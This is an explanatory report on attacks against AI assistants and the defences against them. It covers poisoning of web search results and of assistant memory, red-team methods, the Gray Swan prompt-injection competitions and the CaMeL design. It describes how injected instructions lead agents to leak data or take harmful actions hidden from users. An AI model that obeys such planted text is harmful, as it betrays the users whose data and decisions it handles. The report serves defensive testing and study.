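Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. The objection is reasonable for all these audits, because their testers start from known falsehoods, so the results can't show how often ordinary users get a false answer. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells data on false claims to AI companies for use in guardrails. In the July audit, however, NPR's journalists scored the answers.

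Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that his working paper supports the data-void explanation, which is that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The pattern may not hold for every chatbot. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53% of the time. The developers' choices could cause this without any planted page. DeepSeek's answer about Bucha, for example, followed China's official position.

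### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested how little it takes to fill a data void. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

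The attack met both of PoisonedRAG's conditions with one page. The page ranked at the top because nobody else had written on the subject, and it stated the answer plainly. The chatbots had no second source to compare it with, so the test is not evidence that one page could change an answer on a well-covered subject.

A Business Insider journalist then tried to take the title with her own article, but failed. Germain thinks his claim was too well established by then, partly because his BBC report repeated it while explaining that it was false. If he is right, the first false claim on a topic with little other coverage can be hard to displace, even with another false claim.

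Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo checked later, Google's summary said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating, and ChatGPT called the story fake when pressed. The companies may have fixed the problem, but the answers may equally have changed because news coverage called the claim false. The second explanation has some support, because Google's summary was still repeating another of Germain's inventions, a ranking of traffic police by hula-hoop skill, when the Scientific American host searched for it during the interview.

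On 15 May 2026 Google reworded its spam policies to list attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine as spam. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land (2026), the change applied existing rules and added no new ones. The change may deter businesses that depend on Google for customers, but is unlikely to deter someone who can move to a new website.

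### How an assistant's memory works

Unlike a planted web page, a planted memory does not have to compete for a place in the search results every time someone asks a question.

During a chat, the user may ask the assistant to remember something, or the assistant may decide to save a detail, such as the user's vegetarian diet or preference for short answers. The application saves this as a short note in the user's account, without changing the model. When the user starts a new chat, the application adds saved notes to the model's input, along with the system prompt and the user's question. A memory is therefore grounding data, like a retrieved document, except that it belongs to one user and carries over between chats.

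Nothing in normal operation removes a planted memory entry, so it remains after the user closes the chat and after the web page that planted it is taken down. If the user asks for one product recommendation a week, a single entry could affect about 50 answers in a year.

Saving the entry also makes the assistant treat it as the user's own preference (Microsoft, 2026). Under the instruction hierarchy, a model should give authority to a user's preferences but not to a web page's demand for special treatment. Even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly would favour the company promoted in the entry, because the application no longer records who wrote that entry.

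### Planted recommendations

Microsoft's security researchers found companies planting memories in AI assistants for marketing. Over 60 days, they searched email traffic for links to AI assistants that carried a ready-made prompt. They found 50 different prompts (the summary of Microsoft's post has "over 50") from 31 companies that tried to make an assistant remember the company favourably, for example as a trusted source. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor.

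Most of the prompts sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant and submitted a prompt to summarise the page and store the memory. The user got the summary and had little reason to suspect anything else. As in the one-click attacks on Copilot, the application treated the click as consent. CoSnitch could also plant memories, but Microsoft found only ordinary businesses behind these prompts. Many of them probably used free tools marketed as improving the chance of being cited by AI.

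The study is good evidence that companies are trying this, but it doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in Copilot. The post's most alarming example, in which an executive signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation, is hypothetical.

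The count could underestimate or overestimate the problem. A review of email misses website buttons that nobody shared by email. But the 50 prompts could have produced very few saved entries if most assistants ignored them. To measure the effect, a researcher could open new accounts on each assistant, click the links in half the accounts, and ask all the accounts for the same recommendations a week later.

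### Poisoning, promotion and honest mistakes

Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, relied in about 44% of cases on a post by a company that had ranked itself first. Someone who reads that post on the company's website can see who wrote it and discount it, but not when a chatbot gives the ranking as its own advice. Such a post is not an attack, and the company may have done nothing dishonest.

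Gizmodo reports that a cannabis gummy brand got AI tools to repeat its false claim that its products were "free from side effects". This counts as knowledge poisoning if the company wrote the claim to influence AI answers, and as ordinary false advertising if it did not. Intent is hard to prove from a web page, so Google's policy relies partly on observable signs, such as hidden text or large numbers of near-identical pages. The policy permits paid links if the site labels them.

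The memory prompts are easier to judge because the companies hid them from the users whose assistants they were changing. Openly asking users to save a company as a preferred source would be advertising, but hiding that request behind a summary button makes it poisoning, even if the company deserves the recommendation.

Some wrong answers don't come from planted content. Google's summaries once advised putting glue in pizza cheese, with no sign that anyone had tried to fool them. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models when it asked about false claims circulating online, in some cases even after it had published corrections. Its results show that the models were wrong, but not that anyone had targeted them. An auditor who counts every false answer as a successful attack will overstate what propagandists have achieved. The distinction makes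 little difference to users, but it matters to defenders because removing a hostile website won't correct a model that misreads a reliable one.

### Defending answers drawn from the web

Ranking reliable sources higher and blocking known propaganda is an incomplete defence. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites, but Sadeghi reports that they still repeated Russian false claims, citing other unreliable sources instead. The network also keeps adding domains. Even a trusted site can pass the material on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors using Pravda pages as references.

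Strict ranking also hides good information published on small or unfamiliar sites. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories for which the only correction online was in Turkish. A chatbot found it for him, but one limited to well-known English-language outlets would have missed it. Someone also has to decide which sources count as reliable, and governments and companies will contest those decisions.

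Citations let users check an answer only if they open them, and Germain says people click on links much less often when an AI answer appears. Opening the links may not help either, since a Washington University in St. Louis study cited by NPR found that the sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. A citation can also make a bad source look respectable, as when Copilot listed Pravda among conflicting reports. A warning next to the link would help more than the link alone.

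Requiring agreement between independent sources would have stopped the hot-dog claim, which at first had only one source. It would do less against Pravda's 150 sites, because the software would have to recognise their copies as one source, which is difficult when sites translate or rewrite what they copy. True information also often has a single source, such as a restaurant's opening hours or the first report of an event, and a chatbot that required two sources could not answer questions about it. The fall in refusals in NewsGuard's tests suggests that the industry has instead moved towards answering more questions.

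A better compromise would vary the requirement with the stakes. The chatbot could give opening hours from a single page and name it, but require independent support before recommending a medicine or an investment. If it found none, it could tell the user that the claim comes only from the seller. ChatGPT did something similar in NPR's test when it noted that the figures for a petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media.

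Filling the voids works against both accidental and deliberate poisoning. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search companies work with news organisations to publish reliable material on neglected subjects, and Wack told NPR that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. This takes journalists' time, and they can't anticipate every invented pilot or contest.

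### Defending memory

Microsoft's usual defences against injection, such as separating outside content from the user's instructions, help when a document contains a hidden instruction. They do little against a summary button if the application submits the prompt in the button's link as the user's own, so this attack needs the same fix as the one-click attacks on Copilot.

Users can delete planted memories if the assistant shows them what it has saved. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, they can read their saved memories, delete individual entries or turn the feature off. But they have to think of looking, and an entry that names a plausible company as a good source may not stand out among dozens of others. Recording the source and date of each entry would make a planted one much easier to spot. Turning memory off removes both the risk and the convenience, which may suit someone who uses an assistant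 mainly for financial or medical questions.

Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The answer may reveal the planted entry, but the model generates it from the same poisoned input, so a reassuring answer is weak evidence that the recommendation is sound.

An assistant could instead ask before saving anything. The request would be reliable only if it came from the application, not the model, and showed the exact words to be saved. A user who clicked for a summary would then see a request to remember a company and could refuse it. But if the assistant interrupts people about every small preference, they will start approving without reading, as users of coding agents do with commands. The application could silently save harmless preferences, such as tone, and ask only about entries that name a company, a website or a source to trust. It would need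 a classifier to tell these apart, which would sometimes be wrong.

Companies can also search their records for links that carry memory instructions, and Microsoft has published searches for its own security products. These searches cover up to 30 days of raw data, but a planted memory can last much longer. They would miss a button click from two months ago, so someone still has to check the assistant's saved entries.

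## How defenders test: red-team procedures and public competitions

Microsoft counted the companies that tried to plant memories in people's assistants, but did not measure how often they succeeded. A company can find out how its own assistant would respond by running authorized attacks on it under controlled conditions. OWASP and Japan's AI Safety Institute publish procedures for these tests, and the security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which outsiders attack models from many developers.

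### Planning an authorised test

In its 2025 guide, OWASP advises beginners to start with the applications that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data. It adds that internal applications might be less risky than public ones. EchoLeak is a reason to be careful with that distinction, because an outsider could reach Copilot, an internal tool, by email.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides a test into 15 steps. The first five come before anyone designs an attack and include setting a budget, preparing a test environment and agreeing whom the testers will contact if something goes wrong.

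OWASP's newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, announced on the OWASP page *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, sets out eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described them in July, when the draft was open for public comment. The right-hand column applies each phase to an assistant that answers staff questions about leave and books days off.

| Phase | Work on the leave assistant |
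|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Agree on the goals, the team and the rules |
| Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Work out which model and defences it uses |
| Surface mapping | List every route by which text can reach the model |
| Exploitation | Attack through each route |
| Persistence and escalation | Check whether an attack survives into a new chat or gains new powers |
| Post-exploitation and impact | Establish whose records the attack could reach |
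| Evaluation and reporting | Calculate success rates and rank the findings |
| Post-engagement and remediation | Repair the flaws and keep each attack as a future test |

The threat model lists who might attack and what each attacker can do. For the leave assistant, an outsider can send an email and an employee can edit the wiki, but neither can change the system prompt. Without these limits, testers may spend their time on attacks that nobody could carry out.

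The testers also need data that can leak without causing harm. They might invent two employees, Ann and Ben, and put a unique code in Ben's salary record. They work on a copy of the system that cannot reach the real payroll, and any data that leaks goes to a server they own. The copy should otherwise match the live system, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions, so that the results apply to both.

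Before the first attack, the testers write down what counts as success. For example, an attack could count as successful if Ben's code appears in an answer to Ann, or if Ben's calendar shows leave he never requested. Software can check both without interpreting any language. Setting the criteria first also keeps the testers, or a manager who dislikes the results, from changing them later.

### Testing each layer, then the whole route

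OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends confirming that each control works in normal use before attacking it. Otherwise a tester can't tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

The testers can then check each layer separately. To test retrieval, they put a harmless marked document through the company's real import process and see whether the search finds it. After that, they check how the model responds to an injected instruction in such a document. If an attack fails, they know whether the model resisted it or never received it.

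They can test access rights without the model. Using Ann's credentials, they query the search index directly for Ben's file. If the index returns it, the system fails the test, even if the model would not have used the file, because access controls should have kept it from Ann. They also send a forged request to change Ben's calendar directly to the leave system. If the only rule against this is in the system prompt, the request will succeed.

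OWASP also recommends deleting or restricting a document to check that the change reaches the index and any stored copies. After an attack, removing a poisoned wiki page does little good if the assistant keeps answering from a cached version.

The final tests use the whole production route. The injected email arrives in the inbox, passes through every filter and reaches the model only if the search retrieves it. Sending the same text straight to the model would skip most of the company's protections. The Japanese guide also places tests of individual prompts before tests of the entire system.

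Defenders need to test both the whole system and each layer separately. If the output filter stops every attack, the whole system will pass its test even if the input classifier missed them all, and the company may not find out until the output filter fails. But tests of separate layers can miss a parser differential, because each component may work as designed on its own.

Testers should also try single messages and long conversations, because a model that refuses at first may comply after many turns. OWASP counts any untested route as a finding, so the final report should list those routes as well as the failures.

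### Scoring, repair and retest

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so testers need to run each attack more than once. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing in a single run, but only about a 3% chance of failing in all of five independent runs. OWASP therefore asks testers to report success rates instead of a single pass or fail.

Thousands of runs need an automatic grader, which will make some mistakes. When few attacks succeed, even a small error rate can make most of the reported successes false, as with a guard classifier's alarms. People should therefore review the reported successes and a random sample of the reported failures, because the grader may have missed successful attacks. In Anthropic's first bounty, many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grader.

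The company must then decide which successful attacks matter. OWASP weighs the harm against the likelihood that someone will try the attack, and considers whether alerts would let staff respond in time. It warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it was rare in the test. The Japanese guide also recommends fixing flaws that cause no direct harm, since an attacker may use one as a step towards another. For example, Copilot's explanations of its refusals led to CoSnitch.

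After a repair, testers rerun the successful attack, along with variations on it and a set of harmless requests to check for new false alarms. According to NeuralTrust, the manual pairs each confirmed attack with a detection method and adds the attack to the automatic tests that run when developers change the software. Repeating only the original attack is too narrow a test, since Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak could have passed it and still left open the routes that ReLeak used.

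### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success and no attempt affects another. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. For a success rate p and n attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A similar calculation shows how little a perfect test result can prove. If 300 independent trials all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which 300 failures in a row would occur only 5% of the time:

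(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If every attack in a test fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attacks. A company that has seen 300 attacks fail therefore cannot rule out a success rate of nearly 1%, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

The same problem affects retests. If an attack worked 2% of the time before a repair, five failed attempts afterwards are weak evidence that the repair worked, because the attack would fail five times in a row about 90% of the time even without the repair. Ruling out the old rate with 95% confidence takes roughly 150 failures in a row.

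Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are easier than others. If attacks succeed 2% of the time on half of a company's tasks and never on the other half, the average success rate is 1%. But 100 attempts at each task would break only about 43% of the tasks, compared with 63% if every task had a 1% success rate.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

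Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. The hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Assuming that attempts are independent can therefore overstate the risk from an attacker who repeats similar prompts and understate the risk from one who learns quickly.

The upper bound has the same weakness. A tester may learn little more from 300 slight variations on one prompt than from a single trial. Even 300 varied attacks support the 1% bound only for the kinds of attack the tester chose, and a real attacker may use others.

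### The 2025 agent competition

Public competitions produce more attack attempts, and more varied ones, than most companies could arrange. Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes it as the largest public red-teaming competition up to then. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models for prizes totalling $171,800. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

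The organisers built 44 scenarios in which an AI agent had simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14, and it was not allowed to buy them a gun. In others, participants tried to make the agent leak private records or produce forbidden content. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. They could type to the agent directly or, in many scenarios, plant instructions in outside data that it would read.

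They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed in every scenario at least once. Indirect attacks did much better than direct ones:

| Goal of the attack | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The overall success rate was 12.7%, although 62,000 successes are only about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts. The figures probably differ because the rates count user sessions, each of which could include several attempts. The gap between direct and indirect attacks may partly reflect which scenarios participants chose to spend their effort on.

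An AI grader made the first decision on each submission, and participants could appeal to experts at the UK and US government institutes. Appeals are a useful check, but participants have reason to appeal only rejections, so appeals do little to remove undeserved successes. The researchers used a stricter grader when they later selected attacks for a benchmark.

The benchmark contains 4,700 of the attacks. One attempt per scenario made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attempts raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because every attack in the benchmark had already worked against some model. But the attacks also succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

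### The competition on indirect injection

Gray Swan then organised a three-week competition that allowed only indirect attacks, and published the results in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

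To succeed, most attacks had to make the agent take a harmful action, such as marking an urgent contract email as read, and give the user no sign of it in its final answer. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the answer from 0 to 10, with a score above 7 needed to pass. The researchers based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not test it on this data.

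Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer also met certain conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer met the conditions in about 53% of those cases. For Opus 4.5, that share was about 24%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. An operator who wants to prevent the harm itself, hidden or not, should use the higher figures.

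Opus 4.5's failures were concentrated in a few scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it and broke 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If they had spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios and each attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30.

For most models, the number of successful attacks grew steadily throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For several models, the growth sped up somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. The researchers suggest that participants had found an effective approach and started reusing it, which is another reason that real attempts are not independent.

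The attack success rates reported by Dziemian and colleagues are better read as the results of one well-informed group with limited time than as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, as the paper calls them. Participants did have advantages, since they could see the conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But most real attackers are not limited to three weeks or a share of $40,000 in prizes, and a more skilled team might have found better attacks. The rates also count as failures any attempts that participants never submitted for grading.

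Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and all three companies had models in the competition, so they had a stake in the outcome. The organisers hid the models' names and showed them to each participant in a different random order, which made it harder to favour or target one company. Most models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so their rates may differ in ordinary use.

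In both competitions, a model's capability was a weak predictor of how well it resisted attacks. In the second, the correlation between a science test score and the attack success rate was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The researchers think the developer's training methods matter more.

### Attacks that carry over between models

Attacks written for one model can also work on others, so switching models may not protect a company. Dziemian and colleagues measured how often this happens by running 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 16% against Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5.

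Attacks that broke the most resistant model were the most likely to work on others. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks in the set that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The same asymmetry appeared in the 2025 competition, where models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses.

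Some attacks also carried over between tasks. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A skilled attacker may therefore need to find only one good approach, which less skilled people can adapt by changing a few words.

This weakens the case for using a second company's model to check the first one's actions. The second model may catch attacks that rely on a quirk of the first, but it is less likely to catch attacks that succeed against a very resistant model. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep outside text from controlling its actions.

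Attacks that had succeeded once did not always work again, even on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If a defender tries a reported attack once and it fails, that therefore does not show the report was wrong.

### Why fixed lists flatter a defence

A fixed list of attacks takes few resources to run and lets a company compare two versions of its own system. But the result depends heavily on where the attacks came from. Opus 4.5 would have had a perfect score on a list made only from the attacks on Qwen3 VL, but people who could adapt their attacks broke it in 13 scenarios.

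The public part of Gray Swan's collection has this problem by design. To limit misuse, the researchers released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. That was responsible, but a company that ran them against one of those closed models would learn little about its real risk.

Developers can also train against known attacks. Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks that worked on its own models, to help it fix those models. A later model from that company may then score well on a benchmark drawn from the same competition but resist new attacks less well. Keeping the benchmark private stops outsiders from training on it, but a participating company already has some of the attacks and can train on those.

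Replaying attacks written by people can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *CounterSteer* (2026) proposes a defence against indirect injection and tests it on attacks that participants had adapted to other models. The paper acknowledges that replaying these attacks does not show how the defence would perform against people trying to beat it. An October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences and found that adaptive attacks could defeat defences that had reported attack success rates near zero.

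A company can use a fixed list of attacks to check that an old flaw has not returned, as long as it runs adaptive tests too. The test report should state how many attempts the testers had, since a defence that survives ten attempts may not survive a thousand.

### Results for current models

Published results cover several models released shortly before Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. They give a rough idea of the current level of protection, though the newest models may do better or worse.

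| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, indirect attacks | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Up to 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | Up to 15 | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect tests | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Replay of 2,679 competition attacks | One per attack | 16% |

The Decoder reports the Claude figures and adds that browser attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. The scenarios were not a random sample of browser tasks, so the attack success rate in ordinary browsing could be higher than about 2.3%, the upper 95% bound that a random sample would give.

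TechRepublic reports the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from an August 2026 update. Direct attacks on the same model succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained by rewarding successful attacks. TechRepublic notes that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product.

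Cross (2026) reports later scores for GPT-6 Sol in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The model scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. That would be a modest improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI used the same test for both models.

These results are not comparable enough to rank the companies. Opus 5's 2.0% is a rate within 15 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% is a rate per attempt. The first kind of rate will normally be higher for the same model, so Opus 5's result is probably more impressive than it looks. But the attacks also differed, and OpenAI's may have been harder. The Gemini result comes from an older model and from attacks written for other models.

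Companies also test different things. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks that OpenAI already knew and that came through connectors, which link the model to other services. OpenAI reported a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic reported attack success rates, where lower is better. A buyer who compares the two without converting them could get the ranking backwards.

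Results for the same model can vary widely with the test and the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0.5% in the live competition, 2.5% when Gray Swan replayed the selected attacks, and 63% after 100 attempts on the benchmark of strong attacks. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time and within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

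A buyer should therefore look first for a test that matches the intended use, because a coding result is weak evidence of how an assistant that clicks through websites will perform. Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5.2 system card covers a section on injection against agents, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has one on prompt injection. In either, the buyer should check the number of attempts, whether the attacker could adapt and whether the safeguards were on.

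A fair comparison would give the same people the same scenarios and the same number of attempts against every model. Gray Swan's recurring competitions come closest. Gray Swan had held six rounds of the indirect-injection contest by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The report also describes a three-week public bounty on production agents that several developers are sponsoring. Participants in the bounty attack each model together with the software around it, so the results should give a better idea of how well the products resist attack.

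## CaMeL: limiting what an injected instruction can do

Participants broke every model in both of Gray Swan's competitions, so an operator has to expect some injected instructions to get through. The operator can limit what those instructions can do instead of relying on detection. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design for doing this. It keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the assistant's actions and checks where data came from before acting on it.

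### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can steal data through any agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, the three conditions behind EchoLeak. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. An assistant that cannot send data out may still obey an injected instruction, but it cannot pass private data to the attacker.

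Users can easily create the dangerous combination by accident. Many connect their assistants to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and tools that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Sometimes a single tool is enough, as with GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can write, read private code, and publish what it found in a proposed code change. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products since 2023 and notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Users who combine tools from several suppliers have no single vendor to make such a fix.

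The rule covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete files or pay the wrong account does harm without sending private data out. CaMeL is meant to prevent these attacks too.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", builds on a design from Willison's (2023) *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A planning model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees the contents of emails, documents or web pages. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads that material and returns only values, such as a name or a date. The planning model can refer to these values without seeing them.

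In CaMeL the planning model writes its whole plan in advance, as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and attaches a record called a capability to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the record lists the value's sources and the people who may read it. A value z made from two others, x and y, inherits from both:

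sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, a summary of a public web page and a private salary file has both as sources, and only people allowed to read the salary file may read the summary. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

### Sending Bob a document

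CaMeL's developers illustrate the design with an example that Willison (2025) discusses in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program with five steps:

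1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from them.
3. Have it extract the name of the document.
4. Fetch the document.
5. Send the document to the address.

Suppose an outsider has edited the notes to include an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox. The quarantined model reads the instruction but has no tools to carry it out, and the plan contains no step that forwards the inbox. At worst, the quarantined model returns a wrong address or document name.

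A more careful attacker replaces Bob's address with their own. The plan still runs as written, and without a further check it would send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's developers identified this weakness in Willison's original design and added the capabilities to fix it. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes. A typical policy would allow the email only if the address came from a trusted source or its owner was already allowed to read the document. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter stops and can ask the user.

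CaMeL would also stop if the notes were genuine and Bob was a new client without access to the document. The records look the same in both cases, so the user has to decide whether the address is right.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most published tests of CaMeL use a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives the number of security cases:

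(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

A later version has 949 cases and more attacker goals in the workspace. Programs check the simulated accounts to see whether the assistant completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection might fool it too.

CaMeL made a GPT-4o assistant much less useful in ordinary conditions but no less useful under attack, according to figures in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). Without a defence, the assistant completed 83% of tasks when there was no attack and 50% under attack, and 58% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, it completed 54% of tasks when there was no attack and 55% under attack, and no attack succeeded. The CaMeL figures come from its developers, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them.

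Other researchers have since run CaMeL themselves. Garby, Gordon and Sands tested it on the banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), and *SecureClaw* (2026) compares it with a rival defence.

| Test | Harmless tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' figures for GPT-4o | 54% | 0% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |
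| Garby and colleagues, banking only | 18 of 48 runs (38%) | None |
| SecureClaw | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |

The lowest figure comes from an adapted version of CaMeL, so the adaptation may explain part of the loss. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67%, higher than any of these figures. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as having "comparable task performance", but the reruns do not support this.

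Tasks fail for two main reasons. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 tasks failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted. Policies blocked at least 17 others, although the test contained no attacks. A better planning model should produce fewer wrong plans, but it can avoid a policy block only if another plan achieves the same result within the rules.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies to measure the loss from planning alone. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for groups of agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the plan was fixed before the agent had seen any data. An ordinary agent can change its plan when a search returns something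 unexpected, but CaMeL can only follow branches already in its program.

In the banking test, turning the policies on roughly halved the number of completed tasks, and their measured benefit was small. In 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needed an action that would not normally appear in the plan, so separating the two models was nearly always enough. In the other 47, the plan already contained the kind of action the attacker wanted. Garby and colleagues ran each of these three times with the model MiMo-v2.5. Only three of the 141 attacks succeeded with the policies off, and none succeeded with them on.

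The policies can still be useful, because AgentDojo's attacks are weak by current standards. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got a 0% attack success rate with GPT-4o by having another model remove suspicious text from tool outputs, and the assistant still completed 74% of harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on GPT-5.5 with no added defence. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. The better argument for CaMeL is that its protection follows from its design, so it should also hold against attacks nobody has tried.

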